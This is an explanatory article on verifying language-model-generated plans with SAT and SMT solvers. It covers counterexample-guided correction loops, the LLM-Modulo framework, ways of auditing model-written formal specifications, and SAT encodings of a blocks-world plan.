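# Checking language-model plans with SAT and SMT solvers and correcting them with counterexamples

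## How the propose, check and correct loop works

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from a given starting state to a goal. For decades, specialised search programs did this, but they need the problem in a formal notation. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can turn a request in ordinary words into a plan within seconds, but they do not guarantee that the plan works. One remedy is to have a logic solver check the plan against a formal statement of the rules, and to return any failure to the model so that it can try again.

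Most of this loop is older than language models. The solvers came from research on logical satisfiability, and the propose, check and correct pattern comes from a 2006 method for completing half-written programs.

### Planning problems and impossible steps

The usual teaching example is the blocks domain. A few blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and a single hand that can hold one block at a time has to rearrange them using four actions.

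| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; x is no longer on the table or clear |
| put-down x | the hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| stack x y | the hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| unstack x y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds x; x is no longer on y or clear; y is clear |

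A block is clear when nothing lies on it. An action's preconditions must hold before it, and its effects are everything it changes, so anything not listed in the effects stays the same. The four rows together form a domain model, which planning researchers normally write in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A specification consists of the domain model, a starting state, a goal and any further rules, such as a limit on the number of steps. A plan meets the specification if each action's preconditions hold just before that action and the goal holds after the last one.

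This domain is small, but plausible plans for it easily go wrong. In *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2023) gave their language models two solved problems to learn from. One begins with a tower of six blocks, with b1 at the top and b6 at the bottom, and the goal is the same tower upside down. The printed solution dismantles the tower correctly. Then step 12 stacks b6 on b5, and step 13 picks up b5, which is impossible because b5 is no longer clear with b6 on top of it. The same mistake recurs with b4, b3 and b2. The solution stacks the blocks in the order the goal lists them, top pair first, but a tower has to be built from the bottom. Each line is well formed and names real blocks, so finding the fault requires tracking the state of the blocks from step to step.

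In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) explains such failures by splitting planning into two jobs. A planner has to know the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and it has to assemble them so that work on one part of the goal doesn't block another. Kambhampati argues that language models are good at the first job but unreliable at the second, because they reconstruct likely text word by word instead of searching through states. This is harmless when nobody follows the plan exactly, as with a wedding plan. His evidence is that the accuracy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, collapsed when his group disguised the names of the objects and actions, a change that makes no difference to a conventional planner.

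### What SAT and SMT solvers take in and return

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and decides whether some setting of the variables makes it true. Slides from the Z3 project give an example about getting dressed, with three rules: you must wear a tie or a shirt, a tie requires a shirt, and you can't wear both. The solver returns sat, along with a setting that works, in this case shirt on and tie off. If a fourth rule required the tie, the solver would return unsat, meaning that no setting works.

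SAT is hard in theory. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, so a method that solved every formula quickly would also solve many other hard problems quickly. In practice, SAT solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, according to *Neurosymbolic AI* (Szeider, 2026). *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) lists planning among the many fields that now use them.

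An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers, functions and other structured data. Z3 is the most common one in work on language-model planning. A short example in Microsoft's guide to Z3 declares an integer a and a function f, then requires a to be below 10 and f(a, true) to be below 100. Z3 returns sat and, on request, a specific a and f that meet both conditions. For formulas it cannot decide, Z3 returns a third result, unknown.

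Both kinds of solver look for one setting of the variables that satisfies the constraints, but a checker often has to prove that a claim holds in all cases. It can do this by asking the solver for a case where the claim is false. For example, to prove that 2x equals x + x for every x, the checker asks Z3 for an x where the two differ. If Z3 returns unsat, no such x exists and the claim is proved. If it returns sat, the claim is false, and the setting it found is a counterexample.

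### Counterexample-guided synthesis

In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, described a system that completes programs. The programmer writes a sketch, which is a program with holes where the hard-to-find constants belong, and separately a reference version that may be slow but is easy to get right. The system must fill the holes so that both compute the same thing. As a formula:

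∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

The task is to find values c for the holes in the sketch S so that the completed sketch gives the same output as the reference program P on every input x. A University of Washington lecture gives the more general form ∃P ∀x: φ(x, P(x)), where P is now the program to be found and φ can be any specification it must satisfy on every input.

The formula is hard to solve because it contains both "there is" and "for all". A SAT solver can look for a c or for an x, but it has no direct way to look for a c that works for every x, and 32 input bits give over four billion values of x. Solar-Lezama and colleagues split the task between two SAT solvers. The proposer looks for a filling that is right on a short list of inputs, which starts with one random input. The checker then looks for an input on which that filling is wrong. If it finds one, this counterexample is added to the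 list and the proposer runs again; otherwise, the filling is correct on all inputs. If no filling fits the list, no correct filling exists and the sketch itself is at fault.

In a small example from *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the task is to find a constant for the hole in x × ?? so that the result equals x + x. Suppose the only candidates are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the random first input is 0.

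| Round | Inputs on the list | Candidates that fit them | Proposal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | wrong at x = 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | no wrong input exists |

The input x = 0 rules out no candidates, because they all give the right answer there. The counterexample x = 1 rules out candidate 0, and also 1 and 3, which the proposer had not yet tried. If the proposer had been told only that 0 was wrong, it could have ruled out only that candidate.

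In the 2006 setting, the loop must end because there are finitely many inputs and no counterexample appears twice. How many rounds it takes has to be found by experiment. Solar-Lezama hypothesizes that a few inputs covering the corner cases are usually enough to determine the solution. For AES, a widely used encryption standard, the 2006 system took 655 rounds and about an hour to fill in 32,768 unknown bits. The hypothesis fails when each input gives information about only one small part of the answer. For example, a lookup table for adding two 4-bit numbers took as many rounds as there are inputs. If the inputs and candidates are unlimited, the loop can run forever.

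The original paper described its solver as counterexample-driven. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, by Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, called a generalization of it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which became the usual name. "Inductive" refers to the proposer, which generalizes from a few examples. The proposer and checker don't both have to be SAT solvers, and in a diagram from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture the checker is labeled "insert your favorite checker here".

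### A language model as proposer

Jha and colleagues replaced the search-based proposer with a language model and kept an SMT solver, Z3, as the checker. The solver then only has to check a given plan, which is much quicker than finding one by combinatorial search. The model also lets people state their problem in English.

One of their cases shows every stage of the loop. The request describes six blocks, with b4 on b1, b1 on b6, b2 on b3, and b5 by itself. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b5 on b3, and b6 on b4. The rules must be formalized before anything can be checked, and the researchers used the model for this too. They gave it a vocabulary for states (which blocks are on the table, in the hand, stacked or clear, and whether the hand is free), described each action in English, and asked it to translate the descriptions into Z3's Python notation.

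This formalization can itself introduce errors. For pick-up, the English text requires every block except the lifted one to stay as it was. The printed translation puts that exception in a position that Z3 treats as a search hint, not as a condition. Taken literally, the formula requires the lifted block to stay as it was too. This contradicts the line that puts the block in the hand, so no pick-up could pass. The reported runs did accept plans with pick-ups, so they presumably used a different formula.

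The model then proposes a plan as a numbered list of actions between a start marker and an end marker, and a parser turns each line into an action name and the blocks it applies to. If the parser can't read a line, the model should be told that the format is wrong, since the plan itself may be fine. The first proposal has twelve steps. The first four put b4 and b1 on the table, and the fifth is to pick up b2. But b2 is on b3, and pick-up applies only to a block on the table, so the fifth action should have been unstack.

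So the check fails, and the feedback consists of the first five steps with the remark "Any plan with the following prefix is not correct". Jha and colleagues also describe weaker feedback that only lists the rejected plans. Ruling out a prefix is stronger because it removes every plan that starts with those five steps, much as x = 1 removed three candidates at once. The feedback does not mention a second fault in the same plan, where a later step stacks b5 on b3 while b2 is back on top of b3. The model's second proposal happens to avoid both faults. It unstacks b2 and sets it on the table, then puts b5 on b3, b6 on b4 and finally b1 on b2. The solver accepts this plan and the loop ends.

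In this design, the loop ends only when a plan passes the check. A system in real use needs another way to stop, such as a limit on rounds, for requests that never produce a passing plan.

That exit matters more here than it did in 2006, because a language model has replaced the solver that proposed candidates in CEGIS. Each counterexample was a constraint that the solver's next proposal had to satisfy. A language model receives the counterexample as more text in its prompt, and its next plan may still violate it or repeat a plan from two rounds before. The set of remaining candidates may therefore not shrink, and the proof that the loop must end no longer applies. Jha and colleagues write that counterexamples eventually drive the model to a correct answer, but this is an expectation about how models behave, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

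The "for all inputs" part also changes. A plan for one known starting state, with actions whose effects are certain, can unfold in only one way, so the checker has no range of inputs to search and the counterexample is the step that fails. The "for all inputs" part applies in its original form when a single output has to work for many problems. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), for example, a language model writes a heuristic function to steer a planner's search, and a checker tests a required property of that function over a set of training tasks. Testing stops at the first violation, which the model receives as a concrete counterexample.

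A sound checker never accepts a plan that violates the specification it is given, and a complete method finds a valid plan whenever one exists. The 2006 synthesizer was complete for finite programs, and its checker guaranteed that every program it returned matched the reference version. When a language model proposes the plans instead, the loop stays sound because the solver still checks every plan, but it is no longer complete. If twenty rounds produce no valid plan, there may be none, or the model may have failed to propose one.

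### LLM-Modulo and the case for an outside checker

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed a wider version of the loop in *Position*. They call it LLM-Modulo, after "satisfiability modulo theories", the full name of SMT. A bank of critics replaces the single solver. Hard critics check that a plan is correct in its preconditions and effects, timing and use of resources. For PDDL problems, the natural choice is VAL, the standard validator, which executes a plan step by step against the domain model, but a simulator or a set of unit tests can also be a hard critic. Soft critics judge style and preference, such as whether people would find the plan easy to follow, and may be language models. A plan counts as a solution once all the hard critics accept it.

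Different critics may need the plan in different notations, so each can have a reformulator that translates it. Language models tend to do this translation well. A controller merges the critics' output into the next prompt. That output can simply be "no, try again", or it can identify one fault, list every fault, or suggest a repair. The controller may also deliberately vary its prompts to draw candidates from a different region of the possible plans and bring the loop closer to completeness.

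An expert approves the domain model once per domain, and the user clarifies the request once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues keep both out of the inner loop, partly to save their time and partly to avoid the Clever Hans effect, in which a person who knows the right plan can steer a model to it without noticing. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner.

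If a problem already has a formal specification, a conventional planner could find the plan without a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues concede this wherever such a planner applies, and add that it can then be orders of magnitude more efficient. They are interested in the remaining problems. A planner needs the whole problem in one notation that it can search, whereas a critic needs only enough information to judge a finished candidate plan, and a designer can add critics one at a time. They point to NASA mission planning, where human and automated critics can at best certify that they have no objection to a plan.

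The framework does not rely on the language model to judge whether a plan is correct, because experiments showed that models of the time did this badly. GPT-4 did worse on graph-colouring problems (colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour) when it criticised its own answers, because it passed over correct colourings it had already produced and ended on wrong ones. Kambhampati reports that models both rejected good solutions and approved bad ones. Language models have since become far better at planning, and the position paper's blanket claim that they cannot plan is now outdated.

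A model's judgment of a plan comes from the same kind of process that wrote the plan, and it has an error rate that someone must estimate from tests. When a sound checker accepts a plan, the plan meets the specification, whether it came from GPT-4, a much stronger model or a random generator. In LLM-Modulo, soundness therefore comes from the hard critics, while completeness depends on what the model can generate, so a stronger model improves only completeness. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) also uses a trusted external verifier to guarantee that programs are correct on every valid problem in a domain.

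## Writing the specification and testing that it says what was meant

A sound checker guards only against violations of the specification it is given. If the specification omits a rule, the solver accepts plans that break that rule, and its output doesn't distinguish them from plans it accepts correctly. The solver can't correct the omission by itself because it has no record of what the user meant beyond the specification.

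### Who writes the specification

An expert can write the specification by hand. Hall and Eiers (2026) recount in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* that formal-methods experts did so in three notations for the safety requirements of a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. Someone who knows both the logic and the domain can notice what the source text leaves out. But such people are scarce and take a long time to formalize a large rulebook, so writing by hand is worthwhile mainly when one domain model can be used for many problems.

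A language model can draft a specification much faster than a person, and the user doesn't need to know any logic. But the output is well-formed even when the model has misread the text, so its form doesn't reveal the mistake. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model turns the instructions for an AI agent into access rules, and a deterministic critic then checks their syntax, their vocabulary and whether they contradict one another. These checks would not reveal a misreading, so another check assesses whether the rules reflect the spirit of the source documents.

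The third option is for the model to draft the specification and a person to confirm it. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a system of this kind at Amazon. A language model translates a company's policy document into logic, and people can correct the translation before the system checks answers against it. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues write that reviewers get warnings about unused variables and contradictory rules, test cases, and the rules in plain English. Fixed templates produce that English, so no language model can introduce new errors into it.

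In a planning loop, different people or models can write different parts of the specification. In LLM-Modulo, an expert is responsible for the domain model and the user for the details of each request. A language model can draft the starting state and the goal for the user to confirm.

### Too strong and too weak

A specification is too strong if it rejects a plan the user would have been happy with, and too weak if it accepts a plan the user would have refused. A specification can be both, because it can wrongly reject one plan and wrongly accept another.

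People tend to notice when a specification is too strong, because the loop rejects a plan that looks fine, the counterexample makes no sense, and someone investigates. A specification that is too weak is more dangerous. The loop ends with an accepted plan, so in ordinary use nobody has a reason to check the specification unless a bad plan does visible damage.

*Safe Autoformalization* (2026) checks for the two errors separately. A formula is sufficient, and so not too weak, if everything that satisfies it also satisfies the original request. It is necessary, and so not too strong, if everything that satisfies the request also satisfies the formula. On 20 cases, an oracle that read the context in ordinary language accepted 30 such checks. Of the accepted checks that the researchers could settle formally, 96% held and one was wrong. Some remained undecided because the deciding fact appeared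 only in the ordinary-language context.

### The printed rules for the blocks

The appendix in which Jha and colleagues print their Z3 formulas has examples of both errors, and they are short enough to check by hand. The rule for pick-up relates the state before the action (1) to the state after it (2). For the lifted block b, the code that GPT-4 wrote amounts to six constraints:

1. table₁(b) and clear₁(b)
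2. not hand₁(b)
3. hand₂(b)
4. not table₂(b) and not clear₂(b)
5. for all x: table₁(x) = table₂(x), hand₁(x) = hand₂(x) and clear₁(x) = clear₂(x)
6. for all x and y: stacked₁(x, y) = stacked₂(x, y)

Constraint 5 has the misplaced exception. The code passes x ≠ b to Z3 as the `patterns` argument, which holds only search hints, so the constraint also applies to b. For b, it requires hand₁(b) = hand₂(b), but constraints 2 and 3 make hand₁(b) false and hand₂(b) true. The facts about table and clear conflict in the same way. The fix is to make the exception a condition, so that for all x, if x ≠ b, then the three facts stay the same.

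The repaired rule is too weak because the English description omits a condition. It requires that b is not in the hand beforehand, but it doesn't require the hand to be empty. Suppose the hand holds b2 while b5 lies clear on the table. Picking up b5 satisfies constraints 1 to 4, and constraint 5 keeps b2 where it was, so the hand then holds two blocks. The vocabulary includes a fact called handsfree, but the rule for pick-up doesn't use it.

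The other three actions have faults as well.

| Action | Fault in the printed formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| put-down b | It joins "x is not b" to the unchanged facts with "and" instead of "if", so every block, b included, would have to differ from b | No put-down can pass |
| unstack b1 b2 | One clause freezes every block except b1 and another freezes every block except b2, which together freeze both | b2 can't become clear, so no real unstack can pass |
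| stack b1 b2 | It leaves open what else b1 stands on and what else stands on b2 | The solver can add stacked pairs that no action produced |

The fault in stack could cause a bad plan to be accepted. Suppose the goal includes b2 on b3, and a plan stacks b5 on b3. The formula doesn't determine whether b2 is on b3 afterwards, so a solver may set that fact to true to satisfy the goal. The English description of stack also allows a block to move from the table directly onto another block without a pick-up, which the usual domain model forbids.

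The researchers' system must have used formulas other than the printed ones for pick-up, put-down and unstack when it accepted its six-block plan. The first test would have exposed the contradiction in pick-up, because the printed script ends by using Z3 to search for a pair of states that satisfies the formula, and no such pair exists. Someone would have found the missing condition about the empty hand only by testing for it.

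### Auditing the rules with the solver

Hall and Eiers built VERIMED, which runs such tests on medical-device requirements. They used the 64 safety requirements of the hemodialysis machine, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the translator and Z3 as the solver. All the formulas share a fixed set of 85 variables, such as the blood flow or whether an alarm is active.

Most requirements have the form "if p, then q". For example, if a bolus (a single large dose of fluid) is active and more than 400 mL has gone in, the alarm must sound. Requirement i becomes ρᵢ = (pᵢ ⇒ qᵢ). A separate formula C holds background facts, for instance that flow rates aren't negative. The whole model is M = C ∧ ρ₁ ∧ … ∧ ρₙ. Four audits then look for structural defects.

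| Audit | Formula given to the solver | What unsat means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M | The requirements contradict one another |
| Vacuousness | C ∧ pᵢ | The trigger can never occur, so the requirement never applies |
| Violatability | C ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | Nothing could break the requirement, so it excludes nothing |
| Redundancy | (M without ρᵢ) ∧ pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ | The other requirements already enforce this one |

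For a requirement without a trigger, ¬ρᵢ replaces pᵢ ∧ ¬qᵢ, and the vacuousness audit doesn't apply. When the consistency or redundancy audit returns unsat, the solver can return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that can't all hold together, which shows which constraints to examine.

The model's translation of the 64 requirements was consistent. None of the 39 conditional requirements was vacuous, all 64 were violatable, and two were redundant, each because another requirement made its trigger impossible. For example, requirement 56 puts the machine into bypass mode when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid leaves the permissible range, but under requirement 42 the conductivity must be between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. If the two are read as plain facts about one variable, requirement 42 rules out the emergency that requirement 56 is meant to handle. The vacuousness audit missed this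 because it uses only the background facts C, and the conflict appears only when the other requirements are included.

Running the consistency audit on each action of the blocks domain would find the contradiction in pick-up. None of the four audits would find the missing condition about the empty hand, because they examine only the rules that exist. To find a missing rule, someone has to write down a claim φ that should follow from the specification and use the solver to check whether M ∧ ¬φ is satisfiable. If φ is "the hand never holds two blocks", the solver returns sat for the repaired pick-up rule, with an example much like the one above. Thinking of the claim is the hard part, so an expert's list of things that must never happen is valuable even when a model writes the formulas.

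### How an inconsistent scenario makes every answer pass

VERIMED also checks answers to questions about what the machine must do in a given scenario, and Hall and Eiers used it to test how well models repair rejected answers. If M encodes the rules, s describes the scenario and a is the proposed answer, the system accepts a when M ∧ s ∧ ¬a is unsatisfiable, meaning that no state fits the rules and the scenario while the answer is false.

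This goes wrong if the scenario contradicts the rules. M ∧ s is then already unsatisfiable, and adding ¬a can't make it satisfiable, whatever a is. For example, suppose the question is what the machine must do when the conductivity reaches 17 mS/cm. Requirement 42 excludes that value, so the solver returns unsat for both "activate bypass mode" and "leave bypass mode off", and both answers pass. These passes are vacuous because they occur only when no state fits the scenario. The acceptance rule that Hall and Eiers state doesn't guard against them.

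The remedy is to check whether M ∧ s is satisfiable before asking anything about a, which takes one extra query. An and colleagues' system tests whether the premises contradict the policy before it considers the verdict "Valid", and returns "Impossible" if they do. They found the "Impossible" verdict useful for locating bad rules. In an airline's refund policy, one rule denied refunds to passengers who didn't travel although the flight operated, and another granted refunds to passengers whom the airline had denied boarding. For someone in both groups, the formal policy implied both that a refund was due and that it wasn't. The policy document stated the exception in a different section, and the model had translated the general rule without it.

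A contradictory specification makes a checker accept every plan or reject every plan, depending on what the checker searches for. If it searches for a violation and accepts the plan when it finds none, it will accept every plan. If it searches for a legal run of the plan, it will reject every plan, as it would with the printed pick-up rule. In the first case, a specification so strong that it contradicts itself behaves exactly like one with no rules, which is an exception to the usual observation that overly strong specifications get noticed.

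### Comparing translations with each other

To compare the formulas with the text, VERIMED translates the formulas back into English, has the model formalize that English, and uses the solver to check whether the new formulas are equivalent to the old ones. All 64 requirements passed this check. In a second set of 144 requirements, for a pump that lets patients dose their own painkillers, 135 passed at first and the other nine passed after one round of repair. Typical mismatches were a dropped "else" branch or two swapped values.

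Hall and Eiers also tested whether the solver could detect deliberately altered requirements. They made 256 altered versions, modelled on reports of real incidents with dialysis machines, and the solver distinguished 249 of them from the originals. It did worst on violated limits, distinguishing 60 out of 64. This is good evidence that the vocabulary is detailed enough to distinguish a changed rule from the original. It is weaker evidence about finding errors in a new specification, because the test compares each altered rule with a correct original, which someone writing a specification for the first time doesn't have.

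In a related experiment, Hall and Eiers wrote 64 faulty requirements by hand and put them into the set one at a time. Comparing each faulty set with the original caught 63 of them. All 64 sets were still consistent, so a consistency check alone would have caught none. The machine was supposed to disconnect the patient's dialyzer and sound an alarm when the fluid was too cold, but one of the faulty sets had it do the opposite.

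Their test for ambiguity needs no original. The model formalizes the same requirement five times, with a setting that makes its output vary, and the solver compares the results in pairs. Two formalizations ρᵃ and ρᵇ agree if both C ∧ ρᵃ ∧ ¬ρᵇ and C ∧ ρᵇ ∧ ¬ρᵃ are unsat. Otherwise the solver returns a state that one allows and the other forbids. The test flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. One pair of requirements set different limits for air bubbles at flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, and the formalizations disagreed at exactly 200. The document doesn't make clear which limit applies at that flow, which an engineer can settle in seconds once the solver has found the conflict.

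VERIMED then has the model rewrite each flagged requirement until the five formalizations agree, which worked for all 12. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, though. The original text of requirement 3 has the pump deliver anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume". The clarified text has it deliver at exactly the set rate, so the option of a set volume has disappeared, and the rule has gained conditions about the patient being connected. The user gets to review the new wording, and this case shows why that review matters. (The counts of distinct readings also need some caution. Hall and Eiers report 14 for this requirement, which five samples can't produce.)

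This test wouldn't catch the missing condition in the pick-up rule either. The requirement that the hand be empty isn't in the English, so five faithful translations would all leave it out.

### How reliable model-written formalizations are

VERIMED's round trip comes from Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026). In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, they tested it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. Before any repair, the original and round-trip formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code. These rates are lower than VERIMED's 64 out of 64, probably because statutes are denser than device requirements and the vocabulary here had almost 200 predicates.

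When the formulas disagree, a language model judges which of the three translation steps went wrong, and the system redoes that step and everything after it, for up to three rounds. This raised the share of equivalent rules to as much as 94.7%, with GPT-5.2 translating and Claude diagnosing the faults. The result depended heavily on which model did the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 picked the first step as the faulty one in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, mostly because the prompt told it to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault.

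Since the repair aims only to make the two formulas agree, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, smaller model to compare the meaning of the original and back-translated texts. By this rather noisy measure, rules that failed the equivalence check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, but about 16% of the rules that passed had drifted too. A pass is therefore only moderately strong evidence that the meaning was preserved. The method is also known to miss dropped clauses. If the first translation drops a clause, the English made from it lacks the clause, and so does the second formula, so the two formulas still agree.

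*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this gap with a coverage check, which splits the source text into numbered requirements and checks whether each one appears in the formal policy. It separately checks whether each formal rule is faithful to its requirement, using a back-translator that isn't given the source text and so can't copy the right answer from it. However, the translator and the model that judges the outcome are the same underlying model, so they may misread a requirement in the same way.

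A failed round trip doesn't always mean that the formalization was wrong. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) took 587 formal access policies and had models explain each one in English, then rebuild it from their own explanation. The rebuilt policy was often not equivalent to the original, even with reasoning models. Since the original policy was the reference, the error must have come from the explanation or the rebuilding.

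Every attempt to repair 26 of the Texas rules failed. Amrollahi and colleagues sorted the causes into missing vocabulary, nested combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions, and thresholds that depend on another variable. The faulty clauses in the pick-up rule ("all *other* blocks") and the airline's policy were also exceptions. A reviewer with limited time to check a specification could reasonably start with its exceptions.

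Bayless and colleagues report a soundness above 99% for Amazon's system, but the word has a weaker meaning there than it has for a solver. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. They acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. In their main test, which used policies that nobody had corrected by hand, the system wrongly approved 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. It approved only 179 answers in total, so about one approval in 18 was wrong, and it recognised only 14.9% of the valid answers.

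Those figures come from a cautious setting in which three translations of each answer have to agree. With a single translation, soundness fell to 98.4% and the share of valid answers recognised rose to 28%. For the airline's refund policy, several person-hours of human correction raised both soundness, from 96.8% to 100%, and the share of valid answers recognised, from 25% to 45.5%. However, the test had only 62 questions, and the reviewers had used some of them while making their corrections.

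The study closest to plan checking is *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, by Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025). They took planning problems with finished plans from PlanBench, a standard test set, and had a language model translate each problem and plan into a formal model and a goal formula. NuSMV, a model checker (a program that examines the states a system can reach), then determined whether the plan was valid. With GPT-5 as the translator, 6.87% of cases ended without a verdict because of translation errors. The verdict was right in 95.89% of the remaining cases, or about 89% of all cases. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, without a formal model, it was right in 99.59% of cases and took a third of the time. The older GPT-4o reached 52% with formal models and 80% without.

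So on these problems the formal step made the verdicts worse. Most of GPT-5's errors with formal models were rejections of valid plans, but Ramani and colleagues also saw formal models pass verification without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Their design formalizes every plan from scratch, so each translation can introduce new errors. Writing the domain model once, testing it thoroughly and reusing it avoids most of this risk. Each request then requires translating only the starting state, the goal and the list of actions, and a simple parser can read the actions.

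### Asking the user to confirm the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant in which users approve each rule. The user describes a task in ordinary words, for example a week with a dinner party, tennis lessons and three-hour blocks for writing. GPT-4 extracts the rules, fits each one to a template in linear temporal logic (a notation for statements about order and time), and translates the result back into English. The user ticks the rules that are right and can request new versions of the others. A model checker tests the plan against only the ticked rules and reports any broken ones to both the user and the planner. The planner has three attempts. Sliders let the user mark some rules as less strict than others.

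Twelve people tried the full system and versions with parts removed. They rated the system significantly lower on performance, usefulness and satisfaction when it lacked the step for confirming rules. Five gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had misread their rules and they couldn't correct it. One explained that if the constraints were wrong, every plan would still have to be checked by hand. Several also said that seeing their rules listed helped them notice requirements they had left out of a hasty request, which comparing formulas can't reveal.

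The study measured users' opinions of the system, not how many of the rules they confirmed were correct. Users approve an English sentence, but the model checker uses a formula, which can mean something different. One printed template is for a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm. Even on a generous reading, its formula only requires a dinner party at some point from then on, so a plan with the party on Thursday would pass. Another template is for a counselor who must escort three family members from a waiting room without leaving certain pairs alone together. Its formula forbids those pairs only until all four people are in the waiting room. Since all four start there, the formula is satisfied before anyone moves and forbids nothing afterwards. A language model also translates the plan for the model checker, and users don't confirm that translation.

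Concrete cases test a weak rule better than a paraphrase does, and a solver can supply them. A user who reads the paraphrase "there is a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm" will approve it, but would object immediately to a schedule that the rule accepts with the party on Thursday. An and colleagues describe a system that generates test cases from the formal policy, each with a verdict that provably follows from it. If a reviewer disagrees with a verdict, the error must be in the policy model.

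## Encoding a plan and asking the solver whether it is valid

A solver takes a single formula, so the rules, the starting state, the goal and the plan all have to go into one. The six-block problem that Jha and colleagues label BW-rand-6 is small enough to show how. It starts with b4 on b1, b1 on b6 and b2 on b3, and the goal is b1 on b2, b5 on b3 and b6 on b4. The plan that their solver rejected has these twelve steps:

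| Step | Action | Step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b4 b1 | 7 | pick-up b1 |
| 2 | put-down b4 | 8 | stack b1 b2 |
| 3 | unstack b1 b6 | 9 | pick-up b5 |
| 4 | put-down b1 | 10 | stack b5 b3 |
| 5 | pick-up b2 | 11 | pick-up b6 |
| 6 | stack b2 b3 | 12 | stack b6 b4 |

The plan first fails at step 5, because b2 isn't on the table. The encoding below uses the usual four actions of the blocks domain, not the faulty Z3 formulas GPT-4 wrote for them.

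### Variables for facts and actions

A fact such as "b2 is on the table" can be true at one moment and false at the next, so the encoding uses a separate variable for each moment. The idea dates from 1992, when Kautz and Selman proposed finding plans with a SAT solver (Rintanen, 2021, *Planning and SAT*).

Six blocks give 49 facts: 30 of the form on(x, y), six each of table(x), clear(x) and holding(x), and one for the empty hand. A twelve-step plan has 13 time points, from 0 before the first step to 12 after the last. Each fact has one variable per time point, for a total of 637. There are 72 possible actions (six pick-ups, six put-downs, 30 stacks and 30 unstacks). Each action has one variable per step, which is true if the action happens at that step, for a total of 864. A problem with n blocks needs (n + 1)² facts and 2n² actions, so twenty blocks would need 441 facts per time point and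 800 actions per step.

### Preconditions, effects and frame axioms

The standard encoding, as *A Good Snowman is Hard to Plan* (2023) sets it out, has three kinds of rule. Take pick-up b2 at step 5, which leads from time 4 to time 5. Its preconditions and effects are:

pick-up(b2)₅ ⇒ table(b2)₄ ∧ clear(b2)₄ ∧ hand-empty₄

pick-up(b2)₅ ⇒ holding(b2)₅ ∧ ¬table(b2)₅ ∧ ¬clear(b2)₅ ∧ ¬hand-empty₅

The effects cover four facts. People assume the other 45 stay the same, but a solver may give a variable any value that no formula rules out. With only these two rules, it could set b2 to be on the table at time 4 even though no action put it there. Frame axioms prevent this by stating which facts stay the same.

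Lecture slides by Weld distinguish two ways of writing them. Classical frame axioms go through the actions and list what each one leaves alone:

pick-up(b2)₅ ⇒ (table(b3)₅ ⇔ table(b3)₄)

Pick-up b2 needs 45 of these, and all 72 actions together need 3,180 for a single step. Explanatory frame axioms go through the facts instead, and list the actions that could account for a change:

¬table(b2)₄ ∧ table(b2)₅ ⇒ put-down(b2)₅

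table(b2)₄ ∧ ¬table(b2)₅ ⇒ pick-up(b2)₅

Each fact needs two of these, one for each direction of change, so 98 are enough for a whole step.

### The starting state, the goal and the plan

The starting state fixes all 49 facts at time 0, ten of them true and 39 false. A PDDL file lists only the true ones, so the encoder has to add the false ones. If it left them unassigned, the solver could make b2 on the table and b3 clear, even though b2 is on b3. Steps 5 and 6 would then pass, and the contradiction would appear only at step 10, where b5 goes onto b3 with b2 already there.

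The facts listed in the starting state also need checking. The worked example that Jha and colleagues gave their models starts with six blocks in a tower, but lists all six as clear. From that state, a plan could legally pull the third block out of the middle of the tower. Rintanen describes invariants, which are often pairs of facts that can't both be true in any reachable state, such as on(b1, b2) and clear(b2). Planners use invariants to speed up the search, but checking a starting state against them would also expose an impossible one like this.

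The goal adds three facts at the last time point: on(b1, b2)₁₂, on(b5, b3)₁₂ and on(b6, b4)₁₂.

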